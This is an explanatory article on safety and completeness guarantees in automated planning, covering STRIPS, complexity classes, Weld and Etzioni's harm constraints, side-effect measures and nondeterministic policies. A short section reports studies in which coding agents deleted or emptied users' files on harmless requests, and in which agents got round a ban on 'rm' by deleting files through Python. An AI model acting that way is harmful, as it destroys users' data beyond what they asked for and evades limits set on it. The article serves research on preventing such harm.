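# Completeness and correctness guarantees in safe planning for autonomous agents

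## What it means for a planner to be correct and to be complete

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and the actions available to an agent, and works out a plan. In the simplest case, a plan is a list of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a space telescope or software working through someone's files.

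A plan can reach its goal and still do damage on the way. Safe planning therefore adds conditions that must hold throughout execution. Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet, in *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees*, use the example of a drone that inspects an industrial site and must never fly into the other agents working there.

A planner is correct if every plan it returns reaches the goal and respects the safety conditions. Completeness has two meanings. It can mean that a plan provides for every situation that may come up while the agent carries it out, or that the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists.

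### A planning problem with a safety constraint

Suppose a delivery robot works on a hospital floor with a store, a corridor, an office and a laboratory. Doors connect these in a ring, so the robot can get from the store to the office through either the corridor or the laboratory. Someone in the office needs a parcel that is in the store.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's room and the parcel's place. The robot can be in four rooms and the parcel in five places (any room, or the robot's tray), which makes 20 states. In the *initial state* both are in the store. The *goal* is to have the parcel in the office and off the tray. Each *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes:

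| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move from room x to room y | The robot is in x; a door joins x and y | The robot is in y and no longer in x |
| Pick up the parcel | The robot and the parcel are in the same room | The parcel is on the tray |
| Put down the parcel | The parcel is on the tray | The parcel is in the robot's room |

The table is an *action model*, which describes when the agent can take each action and what the action changes. The format comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at SRI International in 1971. The name STRIPS now also refers to the language they used to write the planner's problems.

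A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout execution, whereas a goal only has to hold at the end. The robot's safety constraint is that it must never be in the laboratory with the parcel on the tray, which rules out one of the 20 states.

The problem consists of a finite set S of states, a set A of actions, a function γ, an initial state s₀, a set G of goal states and a set U of unsafe states. The function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and is undefined if the preconditions of a fail in s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ produces the states s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. It is a safe plan if γ is defined at every step, sₙ is in G, and none of s₀, …, sₙ is in U. The robot has two four-step plans that reach its goal. In both, it picks up the parcel, carries it to the office and puts it down, but one route goes through the corridor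 and the other through the laboratory, and only the corridor plan is safe.

### Correct planners and complete planners

Boutilier and Brafman (2001), in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, call a planning algorithm sound if it generates only plans that are certain to achieve the goals, and complete if it is certain to generate a plan when a successful one exists. Safe planning adds a safety constraint to both definitions. A *correct* (or sound) planner returns only plans that reach the goal and respect the safety constraint, according to its model. A *complete* planner returns a plan whenever a safe one exists in its model.

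Simple algorithms can be both correct and complete. The textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* gives one called forward search, which starts from the initial state with an empty plan. At each pass, it returns the plan if the current state satisfies the goal. Otherwise it lists the actions whose preconditions hold, chooses one, appends it to the plan and computes the next state. The algorithm is correct because the current state is always the one the plan so far leads to, so when that state satisfies the goal, the plan achieves the goal. It is complete because each action of any plan that solves the problem is on the list when its turn comes, so some series of choices produces that plan.

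A real program has to try the choices one at a time. If it follows one sequence of choices as deep as it goes, it may keep moving the robot back and forth between store and corridor forever. The chapter's remedy is to abandon a sequence as soon as it repeats a state. With finitely many states, every sequence then ends, and the search can still find a plan if one exists, because a shortest plan never visits a state twice.

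To enforce the safety constraint, the planner needs one more test, which discards any action that leads into U. Both proofs still hold. Removing a loop from a safe plan leaves it safe, because the shorter plan visits no new states. This argument would fail for a rule about history, such as "disinfect the wheels before entering the ward", because the loop might be the trip to the disinfection mat. The planner's model must then include the condition "wheels disinfected", so that the states before and after the trip differ.

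*State-Space Planning* describes two shortcuts that make the original STRIPS planner incomplete. STRIPS works only on the preconditions of the action it added last, and once an action's preconditions hold, it commits to that action without backtracking. These shortcuts greatly reduce the search, but they also prevent STRIPS from finding a plan to swap the values of two variables, a task that takes three lines of code.

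### Two trivial planners

Neither guarantee is useful alone, because a program can satisfy either one without doing any planning. A program that returns "no plan" for every request is correct because it never returns an unsafe plan, but it also never gets a task done.

At the other extreme, a program could return every sequence of actions that the robot can carry out. It would miss no valid plan, but its user would still have to search the output for one. From the initial state, the robot can execute 47 sequences of four actions. Two of them bring the parcel to the office, and one of those two keeps it out of the laboratory.

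A common way to discourage unsafe states is to attach a large penalty to them. Vermaelen and colleagues point out that if the agent has even a small chance of entering such a state by accident, a very high penalty can produce a planner that avoids the risk by making no progress, while a lower one can make the planner reckless.

### Coverage is a property of the plan

So far each action has had one outcome. Now suppose that the door from the corridor to the office is sometimes shut, and that the robot finds this out only when it reaches the corridor. Entering the corridor is now a *nondeterministic action*, which means that it has several possible outcomes and the agent cannot choose which one occurs. If the door is shut, the four-step plan fails because the robot cannot carry out the next action.

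The robot needs a *policy*, a plan in the form of a rule that assigns actions to states. Some definitions require an action for every state, but Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, allows a policy to omit some. A policy that omits states still has *coverage* if it gives an action for every state the agent could encounter while following it, until the agent reaches the goal.

In Nau's harbour example, parking an item from a ship can leave it in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. One policy has an action only for the first parking area, so execution stops if the item ends up anywhere else. A longer policy also has entries for the other outcomes and always reaches a goal.

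For the hospital robot, a covering policy would be: pick up the parcel, go to the corridor, enter the office if the door is open, press the door button if it is shut, and put the parcel down in the office. It is also safe. But coverage and safety can come apart. A policy that reacts to a shut door by turning back and taking the parcel through the laboratory has an action for every situation, delivers the parcel, and breaks the constraint. (Nau would call it safe, because there the word means that the goal stays within reach from every state the policy can lead to. It has nothing to do with forbidden states.)

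Coverage also has little to do with whether the planner is complete. A planner whose programmer built in only corridor routes may return a policy that covers every state of the door. On another floor, where the only safe route crosses a courtyard, the same planner finds nothing, so it is incomplete. A complete planner can also return a plan that lacks coverage. Nau counts a policy as a solution if at least one of its possible executions ends at the goal, and by that standard a planner can be complete while returning the four-step plan, which doesn't include what to do if the door is shut. Anyone who reads that a planner is "complete" therefore has to find out what counted as a plan. Requiring coverage makes planning harder, and how much harder depends on how much the agent can observe.

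### What a refusal means

Suppose builders close the corridor. The robot can now pick up the parcel in the store but cannot leave with it, or it can go through the laboratory to the office without the parcel. Forward search with the safety test returns failure after four states because there are no new ones to explore.

A complete planner returns a plan whenever a safe one exists, so if it halts without one, no safe plan exists in the model. If a hospital's complete planner halts without a plan because a corridor is closed, more computing time will not help, and the hospital has to reopen the corridor or change the safety rule. If the planner is also correct, any plan it returns is safe. When an incomplete planner halts without a plan, a safe one may still exist. For example, STRIPS fails to find a plan for exchanging the values of two variables, although such a plan exists.

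A complete search can always finish in principle if the problem has finitely many states. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) reports that most versions of the problem become undecidable when numerical quantities such as fuel or money are added, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. A planner for such problems can still be complete in the sense that it eventually finds a plan if one exists. But on some problems without a plan it runs for ever, and its user cannot tell whether a plan might still be found. Similarly, if the operator stops a complete planner after ten minutes, its failure to find a plan does not show that none exists, any more than a failure by STRIPS does.

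### Guarantees hold for a model and a written constraint

The proofs above apply to γ, G and U, not to the hospital itself. People wrote these down, or a program learned them from observed behaviour and introduced errors of its own. If γ omits the fact that the tray tips when the robot brakes, a correct plan can still spill the parcel. If the rule was meant to avoid fumes, and the room next to the laboratory also has fumes but U does not cover it, the planner can send the parcel through that room without violating its guarantee. Vermaelen and colleagues exclude hazards such as hardware failure from the start, and they consider it more feasible to require a small bound on a drone's probability of contact than to require that it never make contact.

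Refusals have the same limit. "No safe plan" means that no safe plan can be built from the actions in the table. The planner does not consider other actions, such as having a porter carry the parcel round the outside of the building.

### What the guarantees cost

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. The definitions below follow *Computational Complexity* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length, and each class is a set of yes-or-no problems.

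- P: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: given a suitable certificate, an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- EXPTIME: the time needed is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial.
- EXPSPACE: the same bound applies to memory.
- 2EXPTIME: the time needed is at most 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial.

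Each class contains the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME. Nearly everyone assumes that P is also smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

The baseline is classical planning, in which the agent knows the initial state and every action has a single outcome. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete: the problem lies in PSPACE, and no problem in PSPACE is harder. ("Complete" here is a term of complexity theory and has no connection with complete planners.)

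The difficulty comes from the number of states. If the robot had ten parcels to deliver and a tray that could hold them all, its 20 states would become about 39 million. In general, n yes-or-no conditions give 2ⁿ states. Breadth-first forward search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, is correct and complete, but it needs exponential memory, as Lettmann notes in *Planning and Configuration*. Bylander's argument uses an algorithm that avoids this. To test whether N steps can lead from state X to state Y, the algorithm goes through all possible halfway states Z one at a time, and tests whether N/2 steps lead from X to Z and N/2 from Z to Y. Each test splits again in the same way. A shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so the halving goes only about n levels deep. The algorithm would be very slow, but it has to remember just a few states per level.

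To show the other half of the result, Helmert and Röger turn any computation that runs in polynomial memory into a planning problem. The conditions represent the computer's internal state and the contents of its memory cells, and each action performs one step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes". A fast planner for all classical problems could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

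Planning remains PSPACE-complete when a safety constraint forbids certain states, provided that the planner can easily recognise those states. The problem gets no harder, because the halving method can skip them, and no easier, because it includes planning with no forbidden states as a special case. Bylander found that planning also stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP), but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. If actions can make conditions true but never false, a shortest plan has no more steps than there are conditions, and the problem drops to NP-complete. Bylander needed much harsher restrictions to reach polynomial time, such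 as allowing actions no preconditions at all.

Guaranteeing completeness can take far more computation than guaranteeing correctness. Checking that a given plan is safe takes a single pass through its states. Proving that no safe plan exists requires ruling out every possible plan, and the time this takes can grow exponentially. These are worst cases over everything the STRIPS format can express, and a planner for one narrow job can avoid them. For a crane that restacks containers and has enough spare space, *State-Space Planning* gives a test of whether the job is possible. The test runs in time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of facts in the description. If the job is possible, the crane can always do it in at most two moves per container by unstacking everything and then building each pile from the bottom up.

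## A 1994 planner that refuses harmful steps

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, describe a way for a planner to test for harm while building a plan, and to repair or drop a harmful step before continuing. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable papers that it has not backed up to tape.

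Weld and Etzioni's planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies a list of constraints. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how good it is, but decided against it because the planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They keep to classical planning and assume that only the agent changes the world.

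### Constraints that forbid only new violations

The user writes a safety constraint as dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence. This constraint protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The sentence is true of f if f is on tape or still on the disk. Deleting a file that is not on tape makes the sentence false.

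For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. Let θ be a substitution, which puts particular objects in place of the variables, so that Cθ could be the sentence about the file paper.tex. The actions satisfy dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. So if C is true of an object at the start, it must still be true of that object after every action. If C is false of an object at the start, the constraint does not apply to that object. For example, suppose a constraint protects the files of a user called Gore from being read by others. If others can read his .plan file at the start, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make readable any of his files that others could not read at the start.

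The hospital robot's constraint was stricter than dont-disturb because it ruled out any plan with an unsafe state, including the initial one. If someone switches the robot on in the laboratory with the parcel already on its tray, no plan is safe by that definition, whereas dont-disturb allows the robot to carry the parcel out. PDDL3, a version of a common language for writing planning problems, also has the stricter kind of constraint. According to *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024), its users can require a condition to be true throughout a plan.

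Strict constraints can contradict each other. If one requires all of Gore's files to be protected and another requires his .plan file to be readable, no plan satisfies both. Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can detect every such conflict when the constraints use full first-order logic. Dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because they protect only what is true in the initial state, and an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. (They may still leave the agent with no way to reach its goal.)

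Weld and Etzioni allow the constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They read it as forbidding any change to whether P holds of anything. That reading works only if P(x) and ¬P(x) are treated as separate constraints. The formal definition protects only what is true at the start, and "P and not P" is never true, so as a single condition it would forbid nothing.

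### The violation test and the four responses

The method extends partial-order planners such as UCPOP. Two years earlier, Penberthy and Weld's *UCPOP* had proved this planner correct and complete. UCPOP works backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that no step achieves yet, finds an action that achieves it, and treats the action's preconditions as new subgoals. It orders two actions only when the order matters.

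Penberthy and Weld give the example of a briefcase with a paycheck inside. The goal is to have the briefcase and a dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Carrying the briefcase to the office would also move the paycheck, so the planner adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and then a step that takes it out.

Weld and Etzioni use the same technique to prevent harm. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects, E, with each constraint, C. A function called violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would break C. For example, if C is "P or Q" and E makes P false, the function returns "not Q", because C breaks if Q is also false. It returns "false" if E and C cannot conflict and "true" if E always breaks C. Unless the result is "false", the planner has to choose one of four responses.

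Suppose the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the paper. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape".

| Response | When the planner can use it | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | Impossible, because paper.tex exists at the start |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false beforehand | Impossible, because the command deletes the file unconditionally |
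| Evade | The planner can ensure that the condition returned by the function is false after the action | The planner adds the subgoal of having paper.tex on tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the command and looks for another way to free space |

If the planner evades, the plan becomes "write paper.tex to tape, then delete it", and the tape-writing step must pass the same test. If the tape drive is broken and there is nothing else to delete, the agent must refuse the user's request, because dont-disturb constraints override orders.

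The rule for disavowing, as Weld and Etzioni state it, is slightly too permissive. Suppose draft.tex is on tape but not on the disk. The agent copies it back to the disk and erases the tape, which the test allows because the draft is now a file. Later the agent deletes the draft. The planner disavows the effect, "draft.tex is not a file", because it was already true at the start. Both copies are now gone, and the constraint, which was true of draft.tex at the start, is false. The planner could close this gap by disavowing an effect only if the constraint was already false of that object at the start.

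### What the test costs

Each call to the violation function takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. (A literal is a basic statement or its negation, such as "paper.tex is not a file".) The responses are also quick to compute. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state's description, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition the planner must make false. To evade, the planner works out what must be true before the action so that the file is on tape afterward.

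Finding a safe plan can still take a very long time, because the constraints change how many plans the planner has to examine. Each refusal removes an option, which may shorten the search. But refusals may rule out all the short plans, and then the planner has to search much deeper or may never halt. Forward search can abandon a sequence when a state repeats, but a partial-order planner has no single current state to compare with earlier ones, so it may keep adding steps.

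### The step that loses completeness

Refusing harmful actions does not by itself make the planner incomplete. If the function returns the exact condition for a conflict, the planner can still use an action whenever confronting or evading the harm makes it safe.

The loss of completeness comes from the violation function. A partial-order planner often adds an action before it decides what to apply it to; for example, it may add "delete x" and choose the file x later. In a footnote, Weld and Etzioni say that when an effect contains such an undecided variable, the function may return an "overly conservative" condition. They write that the planner stays sound and safe but may no longer be complete.

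The footnote gives no example, but suppose a constraint protects only paper.tex and the planner considers "delete x". The exact answer is that the action breaks the constraint if x is paper.tex. If the function instead returns "true" because x might be paper.tex, the planner cannot evade the conflict and has to refuse the action. It then misses every plan that uses the action, even one that deletes an old log file, so the agent may turn down a request it could have carried out safely.

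A test like this is a *conservative check*, which never passes an unsafe plan but may reject safe ones. Weld and Etzioni believe that restoring completeness would make the violation function take exponential time in the worst case, but they give no proof. This is plausible because an action with k undecided variables, each of which can stand for any of m objects, has mᵏ possible combinations, and an exact test may have to distinguish between them.

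The planner could avoid the problem by choosing the file before running the test. On a disk with 10,000 files, it would then have 10,000 delete actions to choose from instead of one.

### Constraints that yield to the goal

Some conditions only need to hold when the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, and its user may want them compressed again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni write this as restore(compressed(f)). If Wₙ is the final state and G the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

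if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last part gives the goal priority. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, leaving it uncompressed does not violate the constraint.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then checks the plan for effects that break a restore constraint and adds a cleanup goal for each. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs from a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too. If it cannot achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

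This procedure can miss a tidy plan. Suppose the agent can search a compressed mail file either by uncompressing it or by using a tool that reads compressed files, and that it has no command for compressing files. If the planner chooses to uncompress the file in the first phase, it cannot restore the compressed file in the second. The planner could go back and change its first choice, but Weld and Etzioni warn that it might then have to try every way of reaching the goal.

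They did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied. Most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible, and they conjecture that the planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If so, the extra work grows linearly with the number of cleanup goals. Failing to find a tidy plan also matters less than failing to find a safe one, because the user still gets a plan that achieves the goal.

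### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to dont-disturb is that someone has to list every harm in advance. The tape constraint protects files that have no backup, but it would not stop the agent from making private files readable by everyone.

Current software agents often cause harm that their users never thought to forbid. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The damage was unrecoverable in 40% of the cases where they could tell. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes how requests for a "clean" or "tidy" result, or low disk space, lead agents to delete files, a pattern close to the 1994 disk example.

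*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless requests, each paired with a hidden check for a specific harm. In one task, the agent had to use a script to append one file to another without adding the same text again if the script ran twice. The agent did this by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks but completed only 37% without causing the harm. These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an earlier agent had succeeded and caused the harm.

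Dont-disturb has one advantage over a list of forbidden commands. Zhong and colleagues found that blocking "rm" does not prevent deletion, because an agent can delete the same file through Python. Weld and Etzioni's test covers effects, so it catches both methods, provided that the action model includes their effects.

Other researchers have tried to do without a list of harms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises two such proposals. Relative reachability penalises actions that make it harder for the agent to reach desirable states later, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue other objectives. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues objected in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) that the agent's own abilities are a poor guide to harm. For example, a tall robot can still reach something it puts on a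 high shelf, but shorter agents cannot.

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change that the goal did not call for. The simplest way to limit side effects is to minimise the number of changed facts, which requires no list of harms. In the disk example, this could lead the planner to delete one large paper instead of 200 temporary files, because that changes only one fact about which files exist. The planner would also skip backing up the paper first, because the backup would count as another change.

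Their better measure counts the goals that other agents could reach before the plan but can't reach after it. Suppose the user may later want to print paper.tex. If the agent deletes the only copy, the user can no longer print it, so that goal counts against the plan. If the agent backs the paper up first and the user can restore files from tape, the goal doesn't count against the plan. The planner would therefore find the 1994 solution without a constraint about backups. Goals can also be weighted. If each goal's weight is the probability that someone pursues it next, the best plan is the one least likely to obstruct that person.

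To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues build a larger planning problem. The planner first reaches the agent's own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. From that copy, it tries to reach each of the other goals, using only the actions available to that goal's agent, and returns to the copy after each attempt. Giving up on a goal has a cost equal to the goal's weight, and all other actions have zero cost.

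They prove that every optimal plan for the larger problem starts with a plan that has the fewest (or least weighty) side effects, and that every such plan is the start of some optimal plan. A planner that always finds an optimal plan is therefore both correct and complete by this measure.

The guarantee is that the plan does the least possible harm, which may not be zero. If the agent can free space only by deleting the paper without a backup, it will delete the paper, whereas under dont-disturb it would refuse. The measure of harm also depends only on the plan's final state. A hospital robot that carries its parcel through the laboratory ends in the same state as one that uses the corridor, so both plans get the same score. A planner that must prevent harm along the way still needs hard constraints.

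In one experiment, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising the number of changed facts lowered it to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while the method that protects goals blocked only one.

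Protecting other agents' goals took much more computing time than ordinary planning. Ordinary planning took about half a second on each of 12 test problems. Planning with protection took 14 to 97 seconds, plus up to 48.5 seconds to build the larger problem, even though each problem had only two to four goals to protect. Irrelevant objects also slowed the method down. When Klassen and colleagues added two copies of every object other than the agents to a storage problem, the time to build the larger problem rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds.

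This only partly answers the objection. Someone still has to list the goals that other people may have, and Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the listed goals could make unlisted ones harder to reach. They suggest the list could include all possible goals, but a problem with n facts has 2ⁿ sets of facts that could serve as a goal. The model also needs a fact for whatever might go wrong. If it cannot represent a broken vase, the planner cannot count breaking one as a side effect. Klassen and colleagues leave aside the further side effects that errors in a learned action model can cause.

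Zhong and colleagues avoid needing a model by making changes reversible. Their file system holds back everything an agent writes or deletes until the user approves it, and it shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so it was up to the user to reject them.

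## Plans that must cover every possible situation

Weld and Etzioni's planner starts from a known state and gives each action one outcome, so it can check a plan by following a single sequence of states. But a robot may not know which shelf a parcel is on, and a door may open on only some attempts, so the same plan can produce many sequences of states. A plan that has to work whatever happens is correct only if all of these sequences reach the goal and avoid the unsafe states. Correctness therefore requires covering every possible situation, because the plan fails in any situation it leaves out.

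### Plans for an agent that cannot look

A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every initial state the agent considers possible, without sensing. In *Planning with Incomplete Information*, Kakas, Miller and Toni give an example in which injection A protects people with blood type O and injection B protects everyone else. If nobody knows the patient's blood type, giving only injection A is a weak plan, because it depends on an assumption that may be false. Giving both injections protects the patient whatever their blood type.

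Palacios and Geffner (2014) define conformant plans formally in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*. Let S₀ be the set of possible initial states. A sequence of actions is a conformant plan if, from every state in S₀, the agent can carry it out and end in a goal state. A safety constraint adds the condition that no state along the way is in the unsafe set U, whichever initial state the agent started from.

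In one example, a robot hand must bring an object to place 3. The object is at place 1 or place 2, and the hand cannot feel whether it is holding anything. If it tries to pick something up while already holding the object, it drops the object at that place. The plan "pick up at 1, pick up at 2, drop at 3" works if the object starts at place 2, but if it starts at place 1, the second action leaves it at place 2. Adding a drop at place 3 after the first pick-up gives a plan that works in both cases.

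To find such plans, a planner can track the *belief state*, the set of all states the agent might be in. Applying an action to every state in the set produces the next belief state. The planner looks for a path from S₀ to a belief state that contains only goal states. To enforce a safety constraint, it discards any action that leads to a belief state containing an unsafe state.

An agent can reduce its uncertainty even without sensors. Palacios and Geffner describe an agent that has to reach the centre of an empty square grid but does not know where it starts. Moving into a wall has no effect, so if the agent moves left enough times, it will reach the left wall. It can reach the bottom wall in the same way and then count its steps to the centre.

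Safety constraints can rule out plans that succeed by trying everything. Suppose injection B were dangerous for people with type O blood. Giving both injections would still protect every patient from the disease, but it would no longer be safe. No conformant plan would be both safe and effective for every patient, so the nurse would need to test each patient's blood first.

### Plans that branch on observations

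A *contingent plan* includes actions that gather information, and what the agent does next depends on the result. "Test the blood, then give A if it is type O and B otherwise" is a contingent plan. Each test result removes some states from the belief state. The plan is correct if every branch ends with only goal states left and no belief state along the way contains an unsafe state.

Sensors do not always remove uncertainty. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) describes a robot in front of a door that may be open or shut. The robot can check the door only if its sensor works, so if the sensor may be broken, the plan also needs a branch for that case.

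A rule that gives an action for everything the agent may observe can still fail. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) describes a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a missing person. The robot can see along its row and column, and it always goes to the farthest point that it can see and reach. In one arrangement of obstacles, this rule takes it to a place from which it sees the person. In another, it reaches a corner from which its starting point is the farthest point, and it goes back and forth forever because it has no memory with which to detect the loop.

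### Weak, strong and strong cyclic policies

In the simplest case, the agent always sees the full state and only the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso distinguished three kinds of policy for this case in 2003. The examples in the table use the hospital robot and the office door that is sometimes shut.

| Policy | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one possible execution reaches the goal | Go through the corridor and assume that the door is open |
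| Strong | Every possible execution reaches the goal after a limited number of steps | If the door is shut, press a button that always opens it |
| Strong cyclic | The goal stays within reach from every state the policy can lead to, but the policy may loop | If the door is shut, press an unreliable button until it opens |

In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) use "safe" as Nau does, without referring to forbidden states. They call a strong policy a "safe acyclic" solution and also count strong cyclic policies as "safe".

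A planner can find strong policies by working backwards from the goal. The method below follows Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, with a safety constraint added. The function γ(s, a) now gives a set of states, one for each possible outcome of action a. Let T₀ be the set of goal states that are not in U. Each further layer, Tᵢ₊₁, contains Tᵢ together with

every state s outside U that has an action a with γ(s, a) ⊆ Tᵢ.

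The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right. So a state joins the next layer if some action leads into the current layer whatever the outcome. If the button is reliable, the states on the robot's route join in this order:

| Layer | State that joins | Action |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | Parcel in the office, off the tray | None needed |
| T₁ | Robot in the office, parcel on the tray | Put down the parcel |
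| T₂ | Robot in the corridor with the parcel, door open | Move to the office |
| T₃ | Robot in the corridor with the parcel, door shut | Press the button |
| T₄ | Robot in the store, parcel on the tray | Move to the corridor |
| T₅ | Robot and parcel in the store | Pick up the parcel |

The robot therefore needs at most five steps. When no more states can be added, the planner has found every state from which a strong policy exists. If the initial state is not among them, the problem has no strong policy, so the method is both correct and complete.

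If the button is unreliable, pressing it may lead back to the same state, so the planner never adds the state with the shut door to a layer. It then cannot add the store either, so the robot has no strong policy, though it still has a weak one. To find weak policies, the planner uses the same procedure but requires only that at least one outcome of the action lie in the current layer.

### Why a strong policy survives imaginary outcomes

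A strong policy for the planner's model also works in reality if the model meets two conditions:

- Whenever the model allows an action in some state, the real agent can take that action there.
- The outcomes listed in the model include every outcome that can really occur.

The initial state, the goal and the unsafe states must also be right, and the agent must recognise the state it is in.

To prove this, suppose the agent is in a state that was added at layer i and takes the action the policy gives. The first condition guarantees that the agent can take this action, and the second guarantees that the result is one of the outcomes in the model. The policy gives this action because all of those outcomes lie in layer i − 1, so the agent is now at least one layer closer to the goal. It therefore reaches the goal after at most i steps, and it never enters an unsafe state because no layer contains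 one.

Outcomes in the model that never occur do not affect the proof, because a policy that handles every outcome in the model also handles the real ones. But the policy may fail if it relies on an action that the robot can't perform. For example, if the model allows the robot to press the button while it holds the tray with both arms, but the real robot can't, the policy fails at the shut door. A complete action model, which allows every real transition and perhaps others, is therefore enough only if its extra transitions are outcomes of actions that are really available.

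Imaginary outcomes make it harder to find a plan. The policy must succeed in every added outcome too, so fewer problems have a strong policy. If the model allows the robot to break down permanently at any step, no delivery has a strong policy, and even a complete planner cannot return one.

The benchmarks for strong planners show how large this effect can be. Aminof and colleagues removed some outcomes from two sets of test problems. In zenotravel, a set about air travel, they removed the outcomes in which an action has no effect, which raised the number of problems with a strong policy from none to all 15. In tireworld, they removed the outcome in which changing a tyre fails, and the number rose from three to 12 out of 15. These changes make sense for comparing the speed of planners, but the new tireworld policies are guaranteed to work only if every tyre change succeeds.

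A planner's designer has to decide which outcomes to include in the model. Leaving out a real outcome can make the plan incorrect, while including many unlikely ones can leave the planner unable to find a plan. The choice is harder when the model is learned from observation, because a rare outcome may not appear in the data.

### Waiting for an outcome that never comes

The proof does not apply to strong cyclic policies. Suppose that, in the model, pressing the unreliable button either opens the door or leaves it shut. "Press until the door opens" is then a strong cyclic policy, because the goal can still be reached after every press. But if the motor is dead, the robot presses the button forever, even though the model includes every outcome that can really occur.

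A strong policy makes progress with every outcome, so removing some outcomes cannot stop it. A strong cyclic policy may depend on a single outcome for all its progress, so it needs a model whose helpful outcomes can actually occur. It also needs *fairness*, the assumption that a possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent keeps trying.

Probabilities can justify fairness. If each press opens the door with probability at least ε, whatever happened before, the chance that the door is still shut after k presses is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.1, this falls below 1% after 44 presses. The calculation fails if the attempts share a hidden cause. For example, the buttons across a hospital may work nine times out of ten because one door in ten has a dead motor. Pressing the button again will not open that door.

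Fairness can also depend on the agent's own choices. In a third arrangement of obstacles, Saribatur and Eiter's search robot reaches a corner equally far from two points. One leads it to the missing person, and the other may start a loop. A robot that chooses at random will probably find the person eventually, but one that always breaks ties the same way may never find them.

The safety constraint holds even when fairness fails. Suppose the planner has checked that every state the policy can reach in the model is safe. If the model includes all real outcomes, the robot will reach only those states. For example, the robot at the dead door never delivers the parcel, but it also never carries it into the laboratory.

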